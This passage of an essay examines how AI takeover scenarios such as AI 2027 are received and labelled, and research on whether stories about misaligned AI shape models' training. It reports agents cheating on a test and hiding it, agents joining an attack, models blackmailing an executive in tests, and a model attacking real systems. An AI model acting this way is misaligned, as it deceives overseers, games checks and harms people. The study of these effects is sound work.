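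The best sign of public action that Trippenbach and colleagues offer is weak. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Searching for a phrase takes little effort, and other news could have contributed to the rise. Still, people responded to true stories about particular families. Unlike takeover scenarios, those stories described something that had already happened, to a victim whom readers could imagine as their own child.

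### How to test the story itself

The Harvard audience heard an argument, Hoes and Gilardi's participants read headlines, and Hou and colleagues' participants read articles. Only the GO-Science workshops used scenarios, but they presented them as summaries and had no comparison group. This evidence therefore can't show whether people respond to a takeover story's narrative form or to its claims.

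An experiment could separate the effect of a story's claims from the effect of its form. One group would read a plot, such as Sable's, told through scenes and characters. A second would read an essay of the same length that makes the same claims in the same order, and a third would read an unrelated story. The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of the claims, and the difference between the first and second would measure what the story form adds. The experiment would need several plots by different writers, including one about gradual disempowerment, since a result from one plot might only reflect its writer's talent.

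The study would also have to be large. If a story's advantage over an essay is as small for AI as it was for health messages, the researcher would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly ten times as many as read Hou and colleagues' warnings.

Participants would estimate the probability of loss of control by a stated year, say how much they worry about it, and rank it against other problems. They could also choose to donate part of their payment or write to a representative, which would measure whether they act when it takes money or effort. The researcher would ask them to list any objections they thought of while reading, to test whether absorbed readers argue back less. A month later, the researcher would repeat most of the questions with the same wording.

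*AI 2027* allows an even simpler test because its two endings share everything up to the committee's vote. A researcher could give half the readers the race ending and half the slowdown ending, then ask all of them how likely a real takeover is. Both groups would have read the same forecasts and arguments about how AI develops before the vote. The endings add their own reasoning about how a takeover or a rescue might work, so everyone should also get a short summary of the reasoning in both. If readers of the race ending still gave much higher estimates, the most likely reason would be that they had just read a story in which everyone dies.

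Higher estimates of the probability of an AI takeover wouldn't by themselves show that a story had informed its readers. The researcher should therefore also ask readers which events in the text were real. Two readers might give the same probability, one because they learned that AI companies cannot reliably read their models' aims, which is true, and the other because they wrongly believe that a company called Galvanic lost control of its AI.

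## How scenarios are labelled and used in public debate

Politicians read scenarios too, and their response depends partly on whether they see them as predictions, warnings or proposals. *AI 2027* reached the American vice president within weeks of publication, and eighteen months later its lead author testified to the Senate. It is much less clear whether the scenario changed anything the government did.

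### From a website to the Senate

According to 80,000 Hours, more than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks. The figure presumably counts visits to the website, so it would include people who stopped after a paragraph. Eli Lifland said on AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

In May 2025 the *New York Times* gave the scenario its own label when it ran a conversation between its columnist Ross Douthat and Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Douthat's opening questions included when Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, would be "fully operational" (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). The headline doesn't match either ending of *AI 2027*. In the race ending, the AIs finish taking over in 2030, and in the slowdown ending they never do.

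Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he was worried and had read Kokotajlo's paper, as Rodriguez recounts in her interview with Kokotajlo. Vance also didn't rule out a pause if AI began to escape human control. This is the best evidence that the scenario reached anyone in power, because it comes from Vance himself. It doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind, since nobody recorded his views before he read it.

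If it did change his mind, the change didn't last or didn't extend to policy. In September 2026 Vance rejected calls to slow AI down and said that Americans "should not be scared", according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). He called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". Two weeks later he dismissed the fear that AI could become a Skynet that seizes nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots, but accepted that the most powerful models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, according to *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026). That plot is the film's, and someone could find it absurd and still worry about governments building robot factories for AI, as they do in *AI 2027*.

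On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI", which was mostly about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. This behaviour is closer to the secret cooperation between copies of Agent-4 than anything AISI saw in its own tests.

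Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, built his five-minute statement on this incident and never mentioned *AI 2027*. He made the same argument as the scenario, but with a real company as his example where he had for years used a fictional one. He said that companies will put AI systems in charge of making AI systems, and that people will depend on explanations written by AI to understand what is happening. He gave a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He asked for far more transparency, complaining that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to around 10%.

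Senator Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if America did, but Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. None of this can be traced to *AI 2027*, because American politicians worried about a race with China long before it came out.

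Other claims about the influence of *AI 2027* rest on impressions. Lifland thinks that many people now entering AI safety because of the scenario understand the danger more clearly than they otherwise would. In a forum thread about AI Futures Project's later plan, Toby Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff read such texts, and that Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo hadn't written *AI 2027*. Both guesses are plausible, but a bill that cites the scenario, or an official who says which decision it changed, would be better evidence.

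### A prediction, a best guess and a year in the title

The introduction to *AI 2027* begins with "We predict", and the prediction is that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In the next sentence, the authors call the scenario their "best guess" at what that might look like. So they were fairly confident of a huge change within ten years but much less confident of its course. The title, however, names a single year, so anyone who remembers only the title and "We predict" will come away with a confident prediction about 2027 that the authors never made.

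"Best guess" describes some parts of *AI 2027* better than others. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the largest questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. The deaths at the end of the race ending, the story's most memorable event, fall somewhere in between. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, and he recalls that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Those odds assume that everything before the deaths came true.

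The team wrote the second ending partly to prevent this kind of misreading. Lifland said they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They had first tried to write a hopeful ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic.

After the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, several newspapers wrongly reported that a leading expert had postponed the predicted end of humanity. The group responded in January 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* and classifies their mistakes.

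Some articles implied that the authors were confident about 2027. *Inc*'s headline referred to an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The journalists are at fault for this, since the authors had stressed their uncertainty several times, and humanity survives until 2030 even in the scenario's race ending.

Others compared the year the group had once thought most likely with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Counting from the title's 2027 adds another year. The group accepts part of the blame, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. At publication, the difference between the most likely year and the medians was in a footnote. The reporters' mistake is understandable,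 since even Kokotajlo seems unsure of the old figures. In a later exchange with readers, he gave Lifland's old median as "2030 or 2032 iirc", while the January list has 2031.

Journalists also attributed the numbers on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were labelled as Lifland's next to the graphs. The mistake mattered because Kokotajlo was better known and his median was about four years earlier than Lifland's. The group has since made Kokotajlo's numbers the default.

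Lifland said the title AI 2027 contributed to people's focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. He still thinks the title did good overall, because many readers concluded that superhuman AI could arrive soon, which is what the team wanted to convey. He may be right, but the team is still partly responsible when readers take the year literally, because it chose the title and gained attention from it.

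### Forecast or advocacy?

A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's post on scenario scrutiny summarises a dispute over *AI 2027*. The economist Tyler Cowen said that it should have been submitted to a journal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the public argument about it was the peer review. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the scenario narrative masquerading as forecasting.

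AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists Marcus among the people who reviewed *AI 2027*, along with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Marcus's criticism shows that reviewers did not necessarily support the scenario. They could only advise on drafts, whereas a journal's referees can hold up publication until the authors answer them.

Cowen has a point about the forecasts, but not about the story. A careful referee could have caught the mismatch between the timelines model's code and its description. Titotal found it in public, as Mowshowitz would have wanted, but only in June 2025, after most of the first million readers had read the scenario. But many referees never run an author's code, and no journal has experts who could review claims about what a superintelligence would do in 2029.

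The authors also got less public review than they had hoped for, even though they offered bounties and said they would bet with anyone who disagreed with a forecast. Lifland told AXRP that there had been some good criticism, but the alternative scenarios were less exciting than he had wanted and too little work had built on the original.

The charge of advocacy is partly true, and the authors don't really deny it. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to fill a gap and to reach a wide audience, because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument. The writer Jasmine Sun, introducing her interview with Kokotajlo, treated scenario forecasting as a way to both seek the truth and advocate. Kokotajlo told readers that the group's first priority is being correct, its second is writing clearly and engagingly for a wide audience, and reaching powerful people is "maybe third".

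A forecast can be right even if its writers want to persuade people, but that aim gives them a reason to choose the more alarming detail whenever two are about equally plausible. Writing a story constantly requires such choices, and nobody outside the project can tell how often the writers chose the more alarming detail for that reason.

Some critics also argue that frightening stories are good marketing for AI companies, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Vance's "Trojan horse" is the related suspicion that companies talk about danger to get rules that suit them. Neither theory fits Kokotajlo well. He left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and the company in his story loses control of its product. But a story in which the leading company builds superintelligence within three years might still impress investors, whatever its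 author intended. In his testimony, Kokotajlo proposed judging whether companies that promise to slow down mean it by checking whether their progress towards automated research visibly slows.

The best defence of *AI 2027* is that it made claims others could check, and AI Futures Project then checked them. The group's list of posts shows five between December 2025 and August 2026 that revise, explain or grade its forecasts. Hardly anyone who writes opinion pieces about the future does this. This defence answers Marcus fairly well for the early chapters, which give revenues and test scores, but much less well for the endings, because readers can't check a prediction of a takeover in 2030 early enough for the result to be useful.

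### The reception of an open recommendation

*AI 2040: Plan A* openly recommends what governments should do, and the criticism changed accordingly. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismissed the plan as the work of "doomers". Semafor's writer disagreed, finding plenty of economic growth in the plan, but objected that it reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed.

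Doubting that anyone would carry out the plan is at least the right kind of objection to a recommendation, and the group concedes much of it with its own estimate of 5–20%. The objection is somewhat unfair to the story, though, because only the American government in it behaves better than expected.

Semafor also suggested that a hopeful message about prosperity might persuade people better than fear, which it considered the AI safety movement's usual motivator. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. He expected to annoy a lot of people through "clumsy framing" and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn the plan into something inspiring. This is an odd position for a group recommending a treaty, since two governments would have to be persuaded to sign it. One participant in the forum thread couldn't work out who the plan was for, and doubted that a text so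 far from ordinary politics would persuade people who work in politics.

Publishing a recommendation may also have changed how people saw the earlier forecast. When Kokotajlo returned to Lawfare's podcast to discuss *Plan A*, the host joked that he had enjoyed having the whole AI community probe "my policy ideas" in *AI 2027*. But *AI 2027* had said it wasn't a recommendation. If an interviewer who specialises in AI policy remembers it as a set of policy ideas, other people probably do too.

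A good forecasting record can likewise lead people to trust a forecaster on other subjects. One reader warned the group with the example of Peter Schiff, an investment broker who had predicted the American housing crash. Television networks invited him constantly after 2008, and he used the airtime to call for an end to the Federal Reserve and a return to gold. His correct prediction of the crash was little reason to trust him on gold. Similarly, correctly predicting what AI can do doesn't show that a group understands treaties with China.

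### What a scenario should disclose

Much of this confusion came from a few facts that readers couldn't easily find. A scenario should therefore state, where nobody can miss it:

1. What it is for, such as forecasting, illustrating a danger or recommending a policy.
2. How likely its authors think it is. They should give one figure for the outcome and another for this particular path to it, with medians beside any year in the title.
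3. Which steps rest on measurements, which on assumptions, and which the writers invented.
4. When they wrote it. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out.
5. What would make them change it.

Predictions that aren't told as stories also need a stated probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction and can't establish how likely the company thought it was. Some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others sound weaker. If the prediction fails, the company can say that it only ever gave the outcome a modest chance.

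The table applies the list to *AI 2027* and to the AI's apology at the entrance to the Misalignment Museum.

| Fact | *AI 2027* | The museum's apology |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gives accuracy as the goal, but says less about the wish to reach a wide audience | Leaves visitors to guess whether it is a joke, a warning or a prediction |
| Probability | "Best guess", with no number for either ending in the main text | None, though the curator told a reporter she wasn't sure it could happen |
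| Measured, assumed or invented | Partly, in footnotes, supplements and expandable boxes | No distinction |
| Date of writing | Gives the publication date, but not that the plan for 2027 goes back to early 2024 | None |
| What would change it | Pays for corrections, but doesn't list events that would count against the takeover | Nothing |

*AI 2027* does far better, as a forecast should. The main thing it leaves out is a probability. Two sentences under the title would have supplied most of it: "We think 2027 is the most likely single year for this, but Kokotajlo's median is 2028 and Lifland's is 2031. Even if AI does take over, we think it's about as likely as not to kill everyone."

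An artwork doesn't have to include a forecast, and footnotes would ruin the joke at the door, but the museum also wants people to worry about real AI. It could put a small panel by the exit: "We made this story up in 2022, and we don't know whether anything like it could happen. The paper clips come from a thought experiment. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe." The curator would have to replace the last sentence whenever a better survey came out.

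## What happens when AI systems are trained on these stories

Companies train language models on text from the public web, including *AI 2027*, plot summaries of *Colossus* and years of argument about whether AI will kill everyone. Some researchers worry that models learn from this text how people expect an AI to behave and then behave that way, in which case a story written as a warning would make the danger slightly worse.

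### How a story could come true

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Predicting well requires learning how different characters behave, for example that detectives in stories question suspects and that computers on spaceships often turn against the crew. In post-training, developers then use example conversations and feedback to make the model a helpful assistant.

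A model told that it is an AI assistant is in a sense continuing a text about an AI. Post-training largely determines how it behaves in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it may do what AIs usually do in the text it was first trained on. It needn't have seen a story about the same situation, because models can learn a general claim from one kind of text and act on it in another. Research papers reporting that AI systems cheat on tests could therefore have the same effect as fiction.

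Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). The essay came out a month before *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo commented on it. The pseudonymous writer Janus and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had published related essays in 2022 and 2024. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

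AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes some early evidence from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake articles and blog posts. Some described Claude as constantly exploiting loopholes to score well on tasks, and others described it as never doing so. Claude exploited loopholes more often after training on the documents that said it did. But the researchers had trained it on these documents in a separate, concentrated step, and ordinary post-training made the behavior much rarer.

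### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea during pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model on about 550 billion tokens each. The model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), far fewer than the leading commercial models.

One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with documents about sinister non-human minds such as HAL. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% extra, written by other AI models. These extra documents described AIs misbehaving for one version and behaving well in similar situations for the other. They included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

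The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short situations, each with two possible actions to choose from. The bad action always offered something useful for many different aims, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from well-known texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, the model is in Agent-4's position, designing its own successor, and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the model's developers or to the model itself.

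The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues kept the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| What the model learned from | Bad choices in situations the extra documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
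| Web text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect extended to situations the examples didn't cover. The bad examples made a small difference in the situations they covered and none elsewhere. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so much about dangerous AI that adding more has little effect. In that case, one more takeover story would do almost no harm, even if removing all such stories would help.

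The results don't show that stories in particular caused the misbehavior. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including ordinary writing about AI, so the improvement could have come from removing stories about AIs like HAL, research papers or something else. The two highest rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they may reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave.

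Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with good examples. The version with bad examples also made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, however, led to a lasting increase in bad choices.

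Adding the good examples in only the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as including them throughout, with final rates of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. A company could therefore add them to a model it has already built. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the researchers trained each one only once and can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily. The most serious limitation is that the models only chose between two written answers, and a model that picks the right answer might not act on it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could write that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out.

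### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

Anthropic has tried something similar on models that act on their own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models blackmailed an executive in a constructed test. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations, with very little tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that, without suitable training, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned, most likely from science fiction, to expect AIs to behave.

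This explanation fits well with the results of a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Post-training had taught it how Claude behaves, but that training apparently carried over only partly to AIs with other names.

The researchers therefore generated clearly fictional stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on 14 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour on the tests. A larger set of documents about the constitution that emphasised positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

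About 12,000 of the stories described the AI's inner life, such as how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychology matters, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

The researchers also reduced misbehaviour without fiction, by training Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. Average misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on 30 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the AI simply did the right thing, reduced it only to 15%. When the AI in such examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. This suggests that including reasons matters more than resembling the tests. Stories may help for the same reason,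 since a narrator can explain why a character refuses.

None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories could correct a fault that came from somewhere else, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to pretrain a large model without the science fiction and see whether it still blackmailed anyone.

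The improvement also has limits outside the tests. By May 2026, Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during AISI's hacking test. Kutasov and colleagues had said that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Tice and colleagues had similarly found that their good examples didn't protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it was later trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Agent-4 goes wrong in roughly this way in *AI 2027*.

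In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effects of training on the stories seem to have carried over to new situations more than those of most alignment training, but a takeover would differ from anything in these experiments much more than a blackmail test does.

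### Should people stop writing them?

Some readers told the *AI 2027* team that it shouldn't discuss misaligned superintelligence at all, in case doing so helped to cause it. AI Futures Project answers that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" beside everything else in the training data. Token counts support this. A 50,000-token scenario would make up one ten-millionth of the 500 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used for the main part of pretraining. Their extra documents in that part came to 5 billion tokens, equal to 100,000 such scenarios.

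A famous scenario adds more to the training data than its own text, because people review it, film it and argue about it. AI Futures Project also concedes that if its story came true in detail, an AI might identify with Agent-4 more than with the Terminator. One expert told the group that texts about a specific, real model are more worrying than texts about AIs in general, because a later model might think the description is about itself. If that is right, AISI's and Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5 could do more harm than any novel. But they are also among the last things anyone should suppress, because without them outsiders would know very little about what happened.

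AI Futures Project argues mainly that post-training shapes a model much more than pretraining does. Its evidence is that Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator and seems to care about animals more than most writers on the web do, apparently because its makers care about them. The argument is convincing for everyday behaviour. But a reader replied under the post that the danger lies in situations unlike anything in post-training, where a model may return to the characters it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues' later account of the blackmail supports the reader's point. AI Futures Project also has an obvious interest in concluding that its scenarios do no harm, though the added bad examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment had a weak effect, which independently supports that conclusion.

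### Filtering and labelling the text

Writers can publish freely if developers deal with the text afterwards. AI Futures Project prefers this approach and points out that AI companies could simply leave misalignment scenarios out of their training data. One reader of Turner's essay wanted websites to block the programs that collect training text, but admitted that no method is foolproof.

Turner also listed less drastic options. In conditional pretraining, developers label documents by the kind of behaviour they show, so they can later ask the model for the good kind. Gradient routing confines what a model learns from certain texts to one part of the network. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related method, which puts knowledge that could be used for good or harm into modules developers can switch off.

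Simple filtering of training data can fail. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why a version of Google's Gemini blackmailed people in Anthropic's test. They traced the behavior largely to the "teacher" model that wrote Gemini's example answers for post-training. In some cases, replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with another model's removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not. This result concerns post-training, so it isn't direct evidence against removing stories from pretraining. But companies now train models on a lot of AI-written text, and behavior that one model learned from fiction might pass to later models through that text, even if they are never trained on the fiction.

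It can also be hard to tell which documents are harmful. Owain Evans, who studies how such traits spread, described one case on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. His team trained a model on innocuous facts about a person, such as a favourite composer, which a filter for evil characters would not have caught. The model connected the facts to Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

A stronger objection to filtering is that models need to know how AI can go wrong. One commenter on Tice and colleagues' work argued that a model that had never read about cheating on tasks would cheat less often at first. But if it discovered a way to cheat during training, the commenter argued, it would be less able to recognise the cheating as wrong, so rewarding it might do more damage. Developers also use AI to watch other AI systems for sabotage, and a monitor that had never read about sabotage would probably be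 bad at spotting it.

Tice and colleagues therefore suggest adding good examples, putting existing discussion of misalignment in a better context, and removing only the most harmful material. Their example of such material is detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect monitoring.

### Writing more good conduct

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. AI Futures Project had already argued that if bad stories can make AI worse, good ones should make it better, and that people who worry about the bad stories should be working on good ones.

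The good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action, sees what it would gain and decides against it. A scenario could do the same. An AI in Agent-4's position could realise that it could make its successor loyal to itself, then tell the researchers what it had found. Human readers would still see the danger, and a model trained on the story would have an example of how to respond to it.

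But novelists and forecasters have little reason to rewrite their plots for this purpose. Tice and colleagues had AI models generate almost 15 million documents, far more than all the world's scenario writers could produce. A company that wants its models to learn from better examples can generate those examples itself and choose when in training to use them. Someone who softened a warning for the sake of future AI systems would change only a tiny part of their training data and leave readers less informed about a danger they might still be able to prevent.
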